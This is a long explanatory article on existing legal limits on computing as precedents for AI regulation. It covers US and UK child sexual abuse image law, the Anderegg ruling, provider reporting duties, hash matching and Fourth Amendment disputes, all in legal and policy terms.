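# Existing Legal Limits on Computing as Precedents for Regulating Software and AI

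## What it means to limit computing by law

Legal limits on computing are rules about what people may store, run, copy, export or connect to with computers. Some apply to anyone who owns a phone or laptop. Possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a crime in the United States and many other countries, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal anti-hacking statute since 1986, punishes people who enter computers without permission. Other rules mostly affect companies, such as the licences that US exporters have needed for certain cryptography, which is software that scrambles messages to keep them private. New proposals to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) raise the question of whether restricting some software, or some uses of computers, would break with how law has treated computing so far.

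In the preamble to its *Right to Compute Act* (2025), the Montana Legislature wrote that governments "increasingly propose far-reaching restrictions" on privately owning and using computing resources for lawful purposes. The Act allows such restrictions only where they are "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest", wording that is now in the Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025). New Hampshire legislators considered a similar bill, but it did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

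The Montana definition of computational resources is very wide, including hardware, software, algorithms, networks, cryptography and machine learning. By that definition, law has been restricting computing for decades, and the words "for lawful purposes" do not change existing crimes. AI did not start this trend. Ohm and Reid (2016), in *Regulating Software When Everything Has Software*, described an ongoing shift "from the regulation of things to the regulation of code", because once a car runs on software, the agency that regulates cars regulates software too. They expected agencies that had worked separately to start overlapping and sometimes to contradict each other. Some rules now have newer targets, in particular trained AI models and very large amounts of computing power.

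### Why a general-purpose computer is hard to regulate

*The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk that the novelist and digital rights campaigner Cory Doctorow gave to a hackers' congress in Berlin, is the best-known account of why computing is hard to limit by law (Doctorow, 2011). It compares two requests to a legislature. A request to ban hands-free phones in cars may or may not succeed, but everybody agrees that a car without the phone is still a car. A request for wheels that bank robbers can't use to escape will fail, because nobody knows how to make them. Computers present the same problem as wheels. A program is just more data for the machine to load, and a machine that can run one program can run practically any other that fits in its memory. A legislator might reasonably suppose instead that spreadsheets and games are separate features, like the car phone, and that a manufacturer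 could leave one out.

A manufacturer can add a second program that detects the forbidden one and stops it. Doctorow argued that every "appliance" is really a complete computer with this kind of spyware on it, which takes control away from its owner. The detection can fail because programmers can write the same function in countless ways, and a filter that recognises one version may miss another.

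Copying also makes software harder to regulate. A copied file is as good as the original and costs almost nothing, and Doctorow told his audience that copying would never again be as hard as it was in 2011. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) draws a similar contrast between hardware and software. Attackers may find powerful computers or drones expensive, but software and published findings are much easier to get, and other researchers were reproducing many new AI algorithms within days or weeks.

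Another problem is that the same code can help or harm. Lawyers and policy people call a technology dual-use when it has both ordinary civilian uses and military, criminal or otherwise dangerous ones. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a program that searches other software for security holes, since attackers can use the same program to exploit holes that defenders use to find and fix them.

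Doctorow concluded that banning particular instructions or messages would be "wholly ineffective" as a means of prevention, but his evidence came from copyright, where a great many ordinary people wanted the forbidden files and saw little wrong in having them. A law can also be useful without making an act impossible, as laws against burglary are. Michael Vermeer takes a more moderate view in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), a study for the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organisation. He found that controls on nonphysical things such as software and know-how are often necessary but not sufficient. He wrote that US cryptography controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, although motivated users got hold of it anyway. Controls like these may be good enough if the aim is to make something rarer, but probably not if the aim is to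 keep it from a few determined people.

### Source code, object code and model weights

Source code is the form of a program that people write and read. The line `x = x + 3` is source code, and a reader with no training can guess that it adds three to a number.

Object code is the same program translated into the form a machine runs. On an Intel-type processor, that line can become three bytes, 10000011 11000000 00000011, which make the chip add three to the number in one of its storage slots. Few people can read object code, and running it doesn't require reading it.

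Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. Take a toy spam filter that counts two words in an email and computes

score = 2.1 × (number of times "free" appears) + 1.4 × (number of times "winner" appears) − 3.0

and that treats the email as spam if the score is above zero. An email with each word once scores 0.5 and goes to the spam folder. An email with "free" once and no "winner" scores −0.9 and gets through. The weights are 2.1, 1.4 and −3.0. No programmer picked them: a training program began with arbitrary values and adjusted them, over many emails that people had already sorted, until the filter made few mistakes. The formula around the numbers is the model's architecture, and with the architecture the weights are the working model. A large language model may have hundreds of billions of weights, but they still sit in files that anyone with access can copy.

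Source code and model weights differ in ways that matter to lawmakers. An expert can usually work out what a program does by studying its source code, but reading a large model's weights reveals very little, and the practical way to learn what the model can do is to run it. It may also be unclear whether a statute that refers to "source code" or "programs" covers a file of learned numbers.

### Where a rule can attach

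If the machine itself is so hard to restrict, a rule needs something else to hold on to. There are six main candidates.

1. Content held. Someone keeps an illegal image in the photo folder of a phone. What counts is what the file shows, even if the owner never sends it to anybody.
2. An act done with a computer. An employee finds a colleague's password on a sticky note and reads her email. The laptop and the mail program are perfectly legal; going into the account is the offence.
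3. A tool. A website sells an app for secretly reading a spouse's messages. A ban on such apps can reach the seller before any customer has spied on anyone.
4. A transfer across a border. An engineer needs a licence to email a program to a customer abroad, though she could send the same file to an American customer across town without one.
5. An amount of computing power. A dealer ships one graphics card overseas freely and needs a licence for a faster one.
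6. Personal data used. A gym feeds its members' photographs into a face-recognition system without asking them. The software may be unobjectionable, and the trouble lies in the photographs.

Real rules often combine these, as when an export licence depends on both the destination and the speed of the chip. Computing power differs from the others because it comes from physical chips that somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and supply with electricity. Vermeer advised policymakers to be wary of any mechanism that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights, and his comparison of earlier technologies supports controls on physical assets. He added that if people can one day easily build dangerous models on general-purpose hardware, there may be no physical asset left that a government can effectively control.

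Two rules can apply at the same point and still have very different effects, so it helps to ask five questions about each: what triggers it, whom it binds, what the enforcer must prove, what it exempts, and where it is enforced. The last question covers both the country or state and the practical place of enforcement, such as a user's device, a company's servers or a customs post.

The Montana Act can serve as a first example, even though it limits the government and not computer users. It applies when a law, permit, policy or similar measure restricts the common or intended use of computational resources. It binds the state and its counties, cities and agencies, but it does not affect federal law, so a Montana company cannot use it to avoid a federal export licence. The phrase "demonstrably necessary" suggests that the government must prove a restriction is needed. The exemptions include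 patent, copyright and other intellectual property rights, and the Act names some interests that count as compelling, such as stopping nuisances from data centres. The Montana Legislature created no agency or penalty to enforce the Act, so people will presumably raise it in court against particular state or local rules.

### Two senses of precedent

In law, a precedent is a court ruling that lower courts in the same system must follow when a later case raises the same point. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit described themselves as treading "fresh ground" on constitutional protection for computer code. Their ruling binds federal trial courts in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware. A federal judge in Texas may find it persuasive but does not have to follow it.

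In policy, a precedent is an earlier case to learn from and isn't binding. Vermeer compared AI with four "analogues": nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He asked whether each posed security or safety risks, whether it was dual-use, how high the barriers to competing in its development were, and whether it had physical assets that a government could control. Only encryption had no such assets. In his judgment, none of the four fully matched AI, and which comparison fits best will depend on how AI develops.

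Both senses matter for AI, and a measure may satisfy only one of them. Courts may uphold a measure that achieved little, which leaves a legislature free to repeat it but with little reason to. A measure may also have worked well in a country whose constitution allows things that the US Constitution forbids.

### Possession offences, tool offences and the mental element

A possession offence is the crime of knowingly holding something, with no need to prove any further harmful act. A tool offence is the crime of making, holding or supplying a device or program that the law restricts because of what it is made for or mainly useful for. Legislatures like both offences because police can step in early and prosecutors do not have to trace a particular injury to a particular file or program.

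Possession offences can also cover harmless people. Lawmakers deal with this mainly through the mental element, which is what the accused must have known, intended or risked for an act to be a crime. For example, a phone may automatically save an illegal picture from a group chat that its owner never opened. If the offence requires *knowing* possession, the owner has not committed it.

When a law restricts a tool, whom it covers depends largely on the mental element of the offence. A bank's security team and an extortionist can use the same program to search for security holes. If the offence requires an intent to break into someone's system, the bank's staff are safe, but the prosecutor has to prove a state of mind, perhaps before any break-in has happened. If it is enough that the program is mainly useful for break-ins, the offence is easier to prove, but it also covers the security team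 unless the law exempts them. This second test is difficult to apply to AI. Brundage and colleagues called AI dual-use "in the same sense that human intelligence is", and it is hard to say what a general-purpose model is mainly useful for.

### Free speech: coverage, protection and scrutiny

People write, publish and discuss code, so many limits on computing in the United States raise questions under the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". *The Coverage/Protection Distinction in the Law of Freedom of Speech* (Tushnet, 2017) distinguishes coverage, which is whether free speech law applies to an activity at all, from protection, which is whether that law blocks the restriction once the activity is covered.

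The First Amendment does not cover a great deal of talking and writing. Two rival firms that fix prices by email use only words, but nobody treats their prosecution as a free speech case. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer lists many such areas in *The Boundaries of the First Amendment*, including antitrust law, securities regulation, criminal solicitation and most of the law of evidence. In these areas, the government does not have to pass a demanding speech test, because the First Amendment "does not even show up". The Supreme Court also recognises some traditional categories of unprotected speech, such as fraud, incitement and obscenity, which governments can generally ban.

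Courts mostly use two tests for laws that restrict protected speech, and the U.S. Supreme Court restated both in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025). Strict scrutiny requires a law to be "the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling state interest". It normally applies when a law targets speech for its content, as a ban on websites that explain how to pick locks would. Such a ban would be struck down if a less restrictive measure could achieve the same goal. Intermediate scrutiny normally applies when a law restricts speech regardless of its content, such as a cap on how many automated messages anyone may send in an hour. The law must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A law can pass this test even when a less restrictive alternative exists.

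Although the two tests are worded similarly, the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) notes that strict scrutiny is very difficult to satisfy in practice, while intermediate scrutiny leaves the government more room. The choice of test can therefore decide a case. That choice has also become harder to predict since the Court held in 2025 that a law aimed at unprotected speech may get only intermediate scrutiny for its incidental burden on protected speech, even though the law refers to content.

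Rational-basis review, the minimum standard for all legislation, is less demanding than both tests. A law passes if any conceivable set of facts gives it a rational basis. An ordinary limit on the size of a data centre, with no effect on speech, would usually have to pass only this review. The Montana Act applies the language of strict scrutiny to state and local limits on owning and using computers, so a Montana county that wanted to limit the size of data centres might have to show a compelling interest and narrow tailoring even if nobody's speech were involved.

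## Criminal bans on possessing and making child sexual abuse images

The ban on child sexual abuse material is the strictest limit that US law puts on the data a private person may keep on a computer. It applies to everyone, even at home, and one file is enough for a prison sentence.

### What the federal statutes forbid

The main offences are in one chapter of federal criminal law, the U.S. Code's *Sexual Exploitation and Other Abuse of Children* (2022). Section 2256 defines "child pornography", the term that Congress still uses, as a picture or video of sexually explicit conduct that fits one of three descriptions:

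- A real person under 18 took part in its making.
- It is a computer image that an ordinary viewer could not tell from an image of a real minor.
- Someone has created or altered it so that an identifiable minor appears to take part.

Stored data counts as a picture if a computer can convert it into one, so the law treats a compressed file the same as a print. It is much less clear whether this definition could cover the weights of an image-generating model, which produces a picture only after someone types a request.

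Sections 2252 and 2252A punish people who knowingly transport, receive, distribute or possess this material. The Justice Department's *Certain Activities Relating To Material Involving The Sexual Exploitation Of Minors*, an archived entry in a manual for prosecutors, describes the two sections as identical with two exceptions, one being that 2252A uses the broader term "child pornography". Section 2252 covers only images whose making involved a real minor. Since 2008 both sections have also applied to people who knowingly open such material in order to view it, including someone who watches a video online and never saves it. Both require a link with interstate or foreign commerce, which a computer from another state or country usually provides.

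In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew that the image was sexual and that it showed a minor. A woman who finds such pictures in an old backup folder on a used laptop she bought, and decides to keep them, commits the offence even if she has no sexual interest in them and no plan to share them.

A first possession offence carries up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if an image shows a child who is under 12 or has not reached puberty. People with an earlier conviction for a related offence face 10 to 20 years. Receiving or distributing the material carries 5 to 20 years even for a first offence. Almost everyone who possesses a downloaded image has also received it, so the prosecutor's choice of charge can determine whether a minimum sentence applies.

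Section 2252, as published in Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020), provides a narrow defence for people who come across the material and get rid of it. The defendant must prove that they had fewer than three items (fewer than three images, under section 2252A), acted promptly and in good faith, and let no one except law enforcement see them. They must also prove that they either took reasonable steps to destroy the items or reported them to a law enforcement agency and gave it access. If the laptop folder has two pictures in it, the new owner can delete them that afternoon and rely on this defence. If it has thirty, she can't use the defence, however quickly she calls the police, and has to rely on the knowledge requirement or on a prosecutor's decision not to charge her.

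Federal law makes no exception for research, according to *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences*, an August 2026 review for the National Association of Attorneys General. The obvious way for AI developers to test whether a model will refuse to produce CSAM is to prompt it for CSAM, but if the model generates an image, the tester may have committed a crime.

### Why the Constitution allows the ban

The Supreme Court built the constitutional basis for these statutes over several decades. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit reviewed the main cases in an opinion reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026).

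In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), a case that did not involve children, the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for possessing three reels of obscene film that police had found in his home. It did so even though the First Amendment does not protect obscene material. Under the test the Court has used since 1973, material is obscene if the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a "prurient" (roughly, shameful or unhealthy) interest in sex, it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The Court held in *Stanley* that Georgia could regulate obscenity in public but had "no business telling a man, sitting alone in his own house" what to read or watch, and that wanting to protect his mind from the films did not justify the conviction.

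In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), a man had sold two films of young boys to an undercover police officer. New York's highest court struck down the state law because it also covered material that was not obscene. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling, and gave five reasons for treating sexual images of real children as a separate category with no First Amendment protection:

1. Protecting children from sexual exploitation is an objective "of surpassing importance".
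2. Distribution is closely tied to the abuse, because the images are a permanent record of it and their circulation adds to the child's harm.
3. Advertising and selling the images gives people a financial motive to make more.
4. The images have very little value, if any, as expression.
5. Excluding them fits the way the Court had handled other categories of speech.

These reasons don't depend on the images' effect on the viewer's mind, as Georgia's argument in *Stanley* did. That difference decided *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), where police had found four sexually explicit photographs of adolescents in a man's home. The Court allowed Ohio to punish him for possession because the state was trying to "destroy a market for the exploitative use of children" and could reasonably expect production to fall if fewer people dared to keep the images. The Court added that the images remained a record of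 the victims' abuse, and that there was evidence that abusers used them to seduce other children.

### Images with no child behind them

Congress extended the ban in 1996 to any computer-generated picture that "appears to be" of a minor. The adult-entertainment industry's trade association challenged the extension, and the Supreme Court struck it down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The government couldn't defend it as an obscenity law, because Congress had not tried to match the obscenity test. It had to rely on *Ferber*, which was about children whom producers had exploited. Virtual CSAM, made without any real child, has no such victims. The Court also rejected the government's arguments that virtual images lead indirectly to abuse or hinder prosecutions, though these arguments were raised again in 2026.

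Nobody in that case challenged the ban on altered pictures of real children, and the Court did not rule on it. As NAAG notes, an AI image that shows an identifiable child therefore still falls under the main child pornography statutes. If a teenager puts a female classmate's photograph through an "undressing" app, the resulting picture can humiliate her even though no abuse took place in front of a camera.

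Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which replaced "appears to be" with "indistinguishable from" and added a defence for anyone who can prove that no actual minor was involved. A House bill, still in committee in July 2026, would abolish that defence and largely recreate the ban that the Court struck down.

The Act's other approach was obscenity law. Section 1466A of title 18 covers an obscene visual depiction "of any kind, including a drawing, cartoon, sculpture, or painting", that shows a minor in sexually explicit conduct (OpenJurist, *18 USC 1466A*). The minor does not have to exist. The penalties are those of section 2252A, with 5 to 20 years for producing, distributing or receiving such an image and no minimum for simple possession. The defence for people who promptly destroy or report fewer than three images also applies.

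In *The Myth Revisited*, Kinsley (2026) examined prosecutions from 2015 to 2025 and found that federal cases against producers of adult pornography had all but disappeared, while prosecutors now used obscenity statutes mainly alongside child pornography charges. Some cases involve images that are clearly not photographs. The Fourth Circuit upheld the PROTECT Act as applied to obscene cartoons, according to Reason's *A Constitutionally Dubious California Bill Would Ban Possession of AI-Generated Child Pornography*. In March 2026, lawyers asked the Supreme Court to review a conviction over a hand-drawn cartoon on their client's computer (Hall and Carpenter, 2026, *Eddie Scott Seaton v. United States of America*).

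### *United States v. Anderegg*

In October 2023, Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent a minor what looked like AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Investigators traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer. The government alleges that he installed Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model that people can run on their own computers, added components that let it produce sexual images, and then generated hundreds of realistic pictures of children. In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, Lee (2026) wrote for a three-judge Seventh Circuit panel that the government had conceded that the images in the charges do not show, and cannot be linked to, any actual child.

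Prosecutors charged Anderegg with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with transferring them to a child under 16. The trial judge dismissed only the possession count. The government appealed, and the Seventh Circuit affirmed the dismissal on 25 August 2026. The other three counts still stand. The ruling is "as applied", meaning that section 1466A remains valid in general but the government cannot use its possession offence against Anderegg on these facts.

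The government first tried to distinguish *Stanley* by arguing that it was punishing more than possession at home, since Anderegg's computer had moved in interstate commerce and he had downloaded the model from the internet. The judges replied that the commerce requirement exists mainly to give Congress power over the crime, and that Stanley's films had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also argued that *Stanley* protects only obscene material showing adults, citing a 2008 Supreme Court opinion that used the words "involving adults". The judges read those words as marking the usual distinction between obscenity and real CSAM, and thought *Stanley* depended on where the material was rather than what it showed.

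*Stanley* left open the possibility that compelling reasons could override the right to possess certain materials, and the government argued that it had such reasons. According to Law.co's text of the opinion, the Supreme Court had already rejected all of them in 2002.

One was grooming, in which abusers may show virtual images to children to draw them into sexual activity. The judges accepted that abusers use obscene images this way, and that realistic ones may be more dangerous than older cartoons. But the Supreme Court had held that the government may not ban speech because it makes a crime more likely at some indefinite future time.

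The government also said that AI images may make sex with children seem normal to the people who view them. The Court's 2002 decision had allowed for such an argument if there was a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse, but the government repeated its old arguments when it could have brought new evidence. The judges looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive. The US Sentencing Commission reported in 2021 that 43.9% of possession offenders had engaged in aggravating conduct before or at the same time as their offence. However, it had reported in 2012 that most research suggested that viewing child pornography does not by itself cause people to commit sex offences. Both findings come from research on child pornography offenders in general, so neither settles the question for AI images.

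A third argument was that banning virtual images would shrink the market for real ones. The Supreme Court had found this implausible, because few producers would risk prison by abusing a child if buyers were equally happy with virtual images.

The last argument was that if investigators can't tell generated images from photographs, they may waste time looking for children who do not exist, and people with real abuse images may escape conviction by calling them fake. The Supreme Court answered in 2002 that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a means of suppressing unlawful speech. Justice Thomas wrote in the same case that the government might have a compelling interest in regulating some lawful images if technology ever made the laws against real ones unenforceable. Technology has probably strengthened this argument more than the others.

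The judges had "some misgivings" about applying a 2002 decision to current image generators, but a lower court has to follow the Supreme Court even when it doubts the result. In a separate concurrence, Lee and Judge Kolar asked the Supreme Court for more guidance. They also raised a point the government had not argued. Researchers had found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset for training image generators. If demand for AI images creates demand for real abuse images to train on, the market reasoning of *Osborne* might apply after all. The judges did not have the evidence to decide this, and one contaminated dataset does not prove that images of a particular child contributed to a particular picture. The argument would be much stronger against someone who had deliberately trained a model on abuse images.

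By early December 2026, there was no public sign of a rehearing or a petition to the Supreme Court. The government's normal 90 days to petition ended on 23 November, although a justice can extend the deadline and a request for rehearing can restart it. In November, Calvert (2026) argued in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* that the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law.

For now, the decision protects very little. It binds federal trial courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Someone who generates an obscene image at home has also produced it, and the trial judge refused to extend *Stanley* to production, which carries the heavier sentence. Someone who downloads an image has also received it, or perhaps imported it. In 2026, the Justice Department announced a prison sentence for an Idaho man who had computer-generated images on his phone and pleaded guilty to importing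 obscene matter. A defendant may also lose the protection by keeping images outside the home. In *United States v. Yener* (January 2026), which NAAG describes, a federal judge in Florida followed the reasoning of the *Anderegg* trial court but allowed the possession charge to proceed, because one of the defendant's devices was with him at a diner and the other was in a storage unit.

### The United Kingdom bans the image itself

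British law bans indecent images of children even when they show no real child. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers indecent photographs of children and, since 1994, "pseudo-photographs", which are images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms that this includes AI images, and that creating, possessing or distributing them was illegal before the new Act. The images need only be "indecent", which is a lower standard than "obscene". The maximum sentence is ten years for making or distributing them and five for possessing them.

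The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 goes further and bans possession of some images that do not look like photographs, such as drawings and cartoons. These "prohibited images" must be pornographic, must be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, and must show certain body parts or sexual acts. The child can be imaginary. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

| Image | Keeping it at home in the United States | Keeping it at home in England and Wales |
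|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a real child's abuse | Crime | Crime |
| Realistic AI image, no real child, obscene | Crime under section 1466A, but protected under *Anderegg* | Crime |
| Realistic AI image, no real child, indecent but not obscene | Lawful, though the holder may have to prove that no real child was involved | Crime |
| Drawing of an imaginary child | Lawful unless obscene; if obscene, the reasoning in *Anderegg* would protect it | Crime if it is a "prohibited image" |

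The British defences are more generous in some respects. A person who received an image without asking for it has a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time, and this defence is not limited to two items. Having a legitimate reason is also a general defence.

The government's case for covering AI images overlaps with the one that failed in *Anderegg*. The government argues in its factsheet that the images make abuse seem normal, that offenders use them to groom and blackmail children, and that their volume may make real victims harder to identify. It adds that the images often feature real children, which would matter in an American court too. Parliament is not bound by the First Amendment, so it could act on all of these concerns without first proving a direct link to abuse. The 2026 Act also makes it a crime to possess an AI model optimised to produce such images.

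Enforcing any possession ban means looking inside private devices. The 2026 Act lets border officers require a traveller to unlock a phone or laptop if the officers reasonably suspect it contains CSAM. A scan then takes about 15 seconds to compare the device's files with a police database of known images. In earlier trials with consenting travellers, officers examined 44 devices, a small sample, and obtained useful intelligence from 70% of them. The scan misses images police have not seen before, including most that an offender has just generated.

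The ban has not come close to eliminating the material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes it, confirmed 311,610 reports in 2025, 7% more than in 2024. Better detection may explain some of the increase.

### Why courts accept this possession ban

American courts have had two reasons for accepting a ban that reaches into the home. Almost nobody has a lawful use for images of a child's abuse, so the ban puts few innocent people at risk, although these now include developers who test AI models. Making the images also harms a child, which gives the government a reason to act that is unrelated to controlling what the holder thinks. In *Anderegg* no real child was involved, and the government lost even though the judges were uneasy about the result.

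In a footnote to *Stanley*, the Supreme Court said that legislatures could still ban possession of other things, such as narcotics, firearms and stolen goods. It added that there may be compelling reasons to ban possession of some recorded material, such as material that the holder has reason to believe could be used to injure the United States. A legislature that wanted to ban possession of a dangerous program or model could start with that footnote. The CSAM cases would provide less support, because many people who defend computer networks keep programs that search for security holes, and writing one does not injure anybody. A model that someone has deliberately trained on abuse images is closer to CSAM, because its maker has used the record of a real child's abuse.

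## Duties on companies to detect and report illegal material

A possession ban is hard to enforce on the user's own machine, because police need a reason to search a particular home or hard drive. Companies that store people's files and carry their messages therefore now do much of the detection work. The *Anderegg* investigation began with a report from Instagram's owner, and the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Stephen Johnson* (2026) describes a similar case. In 2020 Johnson uploaded more than two hundred abuse videos to his Google Drive account. Google's software recognised some of them and sent nineteen reports without any employee opening the files. The reports reached a detective in Washington, who eventually got warrants for the account and for Johnson's home. Johnson was convicted and sentenced to 90 months in prison.

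### Section 2258A step by step

Section 2258A of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, applies to companies that offer the public communication or remote computing services, such as email, social media and cloud storage. A provider's duty to report begins when it has "actual knowledge" of facts that point to crimes involving CSAM, the sex trafficking of a minor, or enticing a child into sexual activity. It must then report "as soon as reasonably possible" to the CyberTipline, which is run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit organisation. NCMEC makes the reports available to the police. A provider may also report a crime that someone is still planning, but does not have to.

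Under the statute, a report must include the provider's contact details, but the provider decides whether to include most of what an investigator would want, such as the user's identity and the files themselves. The provider must then preserve the contents of the report for a year.

Congress strengthened these rules in May 2024 with the *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), or REPORT Act. Providers previously had to report only CSAM, and Tech Policy Press' *REPORT Act* notes that they had to preserve reports for only 90 days. The Act required them to report trafficking and enticement too. It also raised the fines for providers that knowingly and willfully fail to report, which had been up to $150,000 for a first failure. The Free Speech Coalition's *REPORT Act*, a page by the adult industry's trade association, gives the new maximum as $600,000 for small companies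 and $850,000 for large ones, rising to $1 million for later failures.

Under subsection (f) of the statute, providers need not monitor their users or "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for illegal material. A storage company that never scans and never gets a complaint has nothing to report and breaks no law, while a competitor that scans must report any illegal material it finds. This seems to give companies a reason not to scan, but many do anyway because they do not want to host the material or be known for hosting it.

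### How hash matching works

Most scanning relies on hash matching, which compares a short fingerprint of a file, called a hash, with the hashes of known illegal files. At Google, a trained reviewer first classifies an image as CSAM, and software then adds its hash to a database. When a user uploads a file, the software checks its hash against the database.

An exact hash depends on every bit of the file. MD5, the type apparently used in the Eleventh Circuit case *United States v. Brillhart* (2026), turns a file of any size into 32 characters. Identical files always have the same hash, and different files very rarely share one by accident. The court collected estimates of that chance from earlier cases, ranging from less than one in a billion down to one in nine quintillion. But changing even one pixel of an illegal picture gives it a new hash, so the software no longer recognises a picture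 that someone has cropped or re-saved.

Perceptual hashes are meant to stay nearly the same after such changes. A simple version might shrink a picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares and produce 64 digits, with 1 for each square lighter than the average and 0 for each darker one. A compressed copy of the picture might differ from the original in two or three digits, and an unrelated picture in about thirty. If the software accepts up to five differences as a match, it will catch the copy. PhotoDNA, a widely used Microsoft tool, applies the same idea with much finer measurements. Allowing more differences catches more altered copies, but also more innocent pictures that look similar.

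Neither kind of hash can recognise a new image of abuse, whether generated or photographed, because hashes only find copies of images already on a list. Companies can train programs called classifiers to estimate what an unfamiliar picture shows, but a classifier can misjudge, for example by mistaking a family's beach photograph for abuse.

Even a very accurate system makes many mistakes at the scale of a large company. Suppose a company scans 10 billion images and its software wrongly matches one innocent image in 10 million. It will flag 1,000 innocent images. The share of flags that are wrong depends on how common illegal images are. If one image in a million is illegal and the software finds them all, it will flag 10,000 illegal images, and about 9% of all flags will be wrong. If only one in 100 million is illegal, the same software will flag 100 illegal images, and about 91% of all flags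 will be wrong. This is a reason to have a person check matches before the police act on them, although Google sent Johnson's files without that check.

### The CyberTipline figures

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025 and has received more than 226 million since it began, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). About 1.5 million of the 2025 reports had some link to generative AI, according to ThreatCluster's *NCMEC Reports Surge in Child Exploitation Linked to AI*.

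These figures count reports, not offenders, victims or images. Johnson alone accounted for nineteen reports. In *United States of America v. Peter Braun* (Eastern District of Wisconsin, 2025), Microsoft and Google sent four reports about two images. The total also depends on how hard companies look and what the law requires them to report. NCMEC recorded a 323% rise in child sex trafficking reports after the REPORT Act made them mandatory, but this does not mean that trafficking rose fourfold. A company that does not scan may add almost nothing to the total, however much abuse material its users share.

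The AI figure is even harder to interpret. A link to AI may mean that a user generated an illegal image, uploaded an existing one to a chatbot, or typed a request that the model refused. OpenAI reports both uploads and requests, according to *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. More than 200,000 of NCMEC's AI-linked reports contain too little information to tell how AI was used. NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025. The companies that sent the files had labelled just over 11,000, even though the reporting form has had an option for this since October 2023. Even the higher number is probably too low, since staff can only label what they recognise.

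Incomplete reports are a problem beyond AI. ThreatCluster describes a Senate Judiciary Committee investigation of eight companies, including Meta and Roblox, whose roughly 17 million reports often lacked details that investigators need. When a law lets companies decide what to include, they will tend to send reports like these, and higher fines for failing to report don't make the reports more useful.

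### Why Congress has not ordered companies to search

The obstacle to Congress requiring companies to scan for illegal material is the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches by the government and generally requires a warrant based on probable cause. It does not apply to searches that private parties make for their own reasons.

The leading case is *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984). FedEx employees opened a damaged package, found bags of white powder and called federal drug agents. An agent could look at the bags without a warrant because he would learn nothing that the employees had not already learned. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), by contrast, the FBI needed a warrant to play some misdelivered films because employees of a private company had only read the labels on the boxes.

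A company that scans its own servers is in the same position as FedEx. If a statute required the scanning, a court might treat the company as a government agent, and its scans would then be government searches of billions of private files without a warrant or any suspicion of the owners. In the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Adam Blocker* (2026), Judge Easterbrook observed that a company carrying out "a governmental program imposing duties" might be a government agent. Subsection (f) avoids this problem by letting companies decide whether to scan. Dropbox, which had reported Blocker, said it searched for its own business reasons, which made the search look private. Congress has never passed a general scanning mandate, so courts have not ruled on one.

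Courts also disagree about whether NCMEC is a governmental entity or agent. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software had found a match for one of an email's four attachments, and NCMEC opened the email and all four attachments. The Tenth Circuit, in an opinion by then-Judge Gorsuch, held that NCMEC was a governmental entity or agent and had examined more than AOL had. The Fifth Circuit has since disagreed about NCMEC's status.

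Courts disagree more sharply about whether a police officer may open a hash-matched file that nobody at the company has opened:

| Position | Federal appeals courts |
|---|---|
| No warrant needed for an exact match | Fifth (*Reddick*, 2018), Sixth (*Miller*, 2020), Eleventh (*Brillhart*, 2026) |
| Warrant needed even for an exact match | Ninth (*Wilson*, 2021), Second (*Maher*, 2024), Fourth (*Lowers*, 2026) |
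| Left open for inexact matches | D.C. (*Johnson*, 2026) |

The courts disagree partly about what a hash is. In *Wilson*, the Ninth Circuit compared Google's report to the labels in *Walter*, because the officer knew from the report roughly what kind of image to expect but saw exactly what was in it only when he opened the file. The Eleventh Circuit replied that a hash is closer to the content than to a label, because it is computed from the same ones and zeros as the picture. On that view, a match shows that a human reviewer has already seen the same image, so the officer learns nothing important by opening the file.

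But *Wilson* also made an argument that doesn't depend on how accurate the matching is. Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so if police find incriminating papers in your neighbour's house, with a note that you have identical copies, they still need a warrant to take yours. Judge Adelman made the related point in *Braun* that the Supreme Court has never let police skip a warrant just because they are sure what they will find. This seems the better argument, and following it burdens the police little, because a reliable match can itself supply the probable cause for a warrant.

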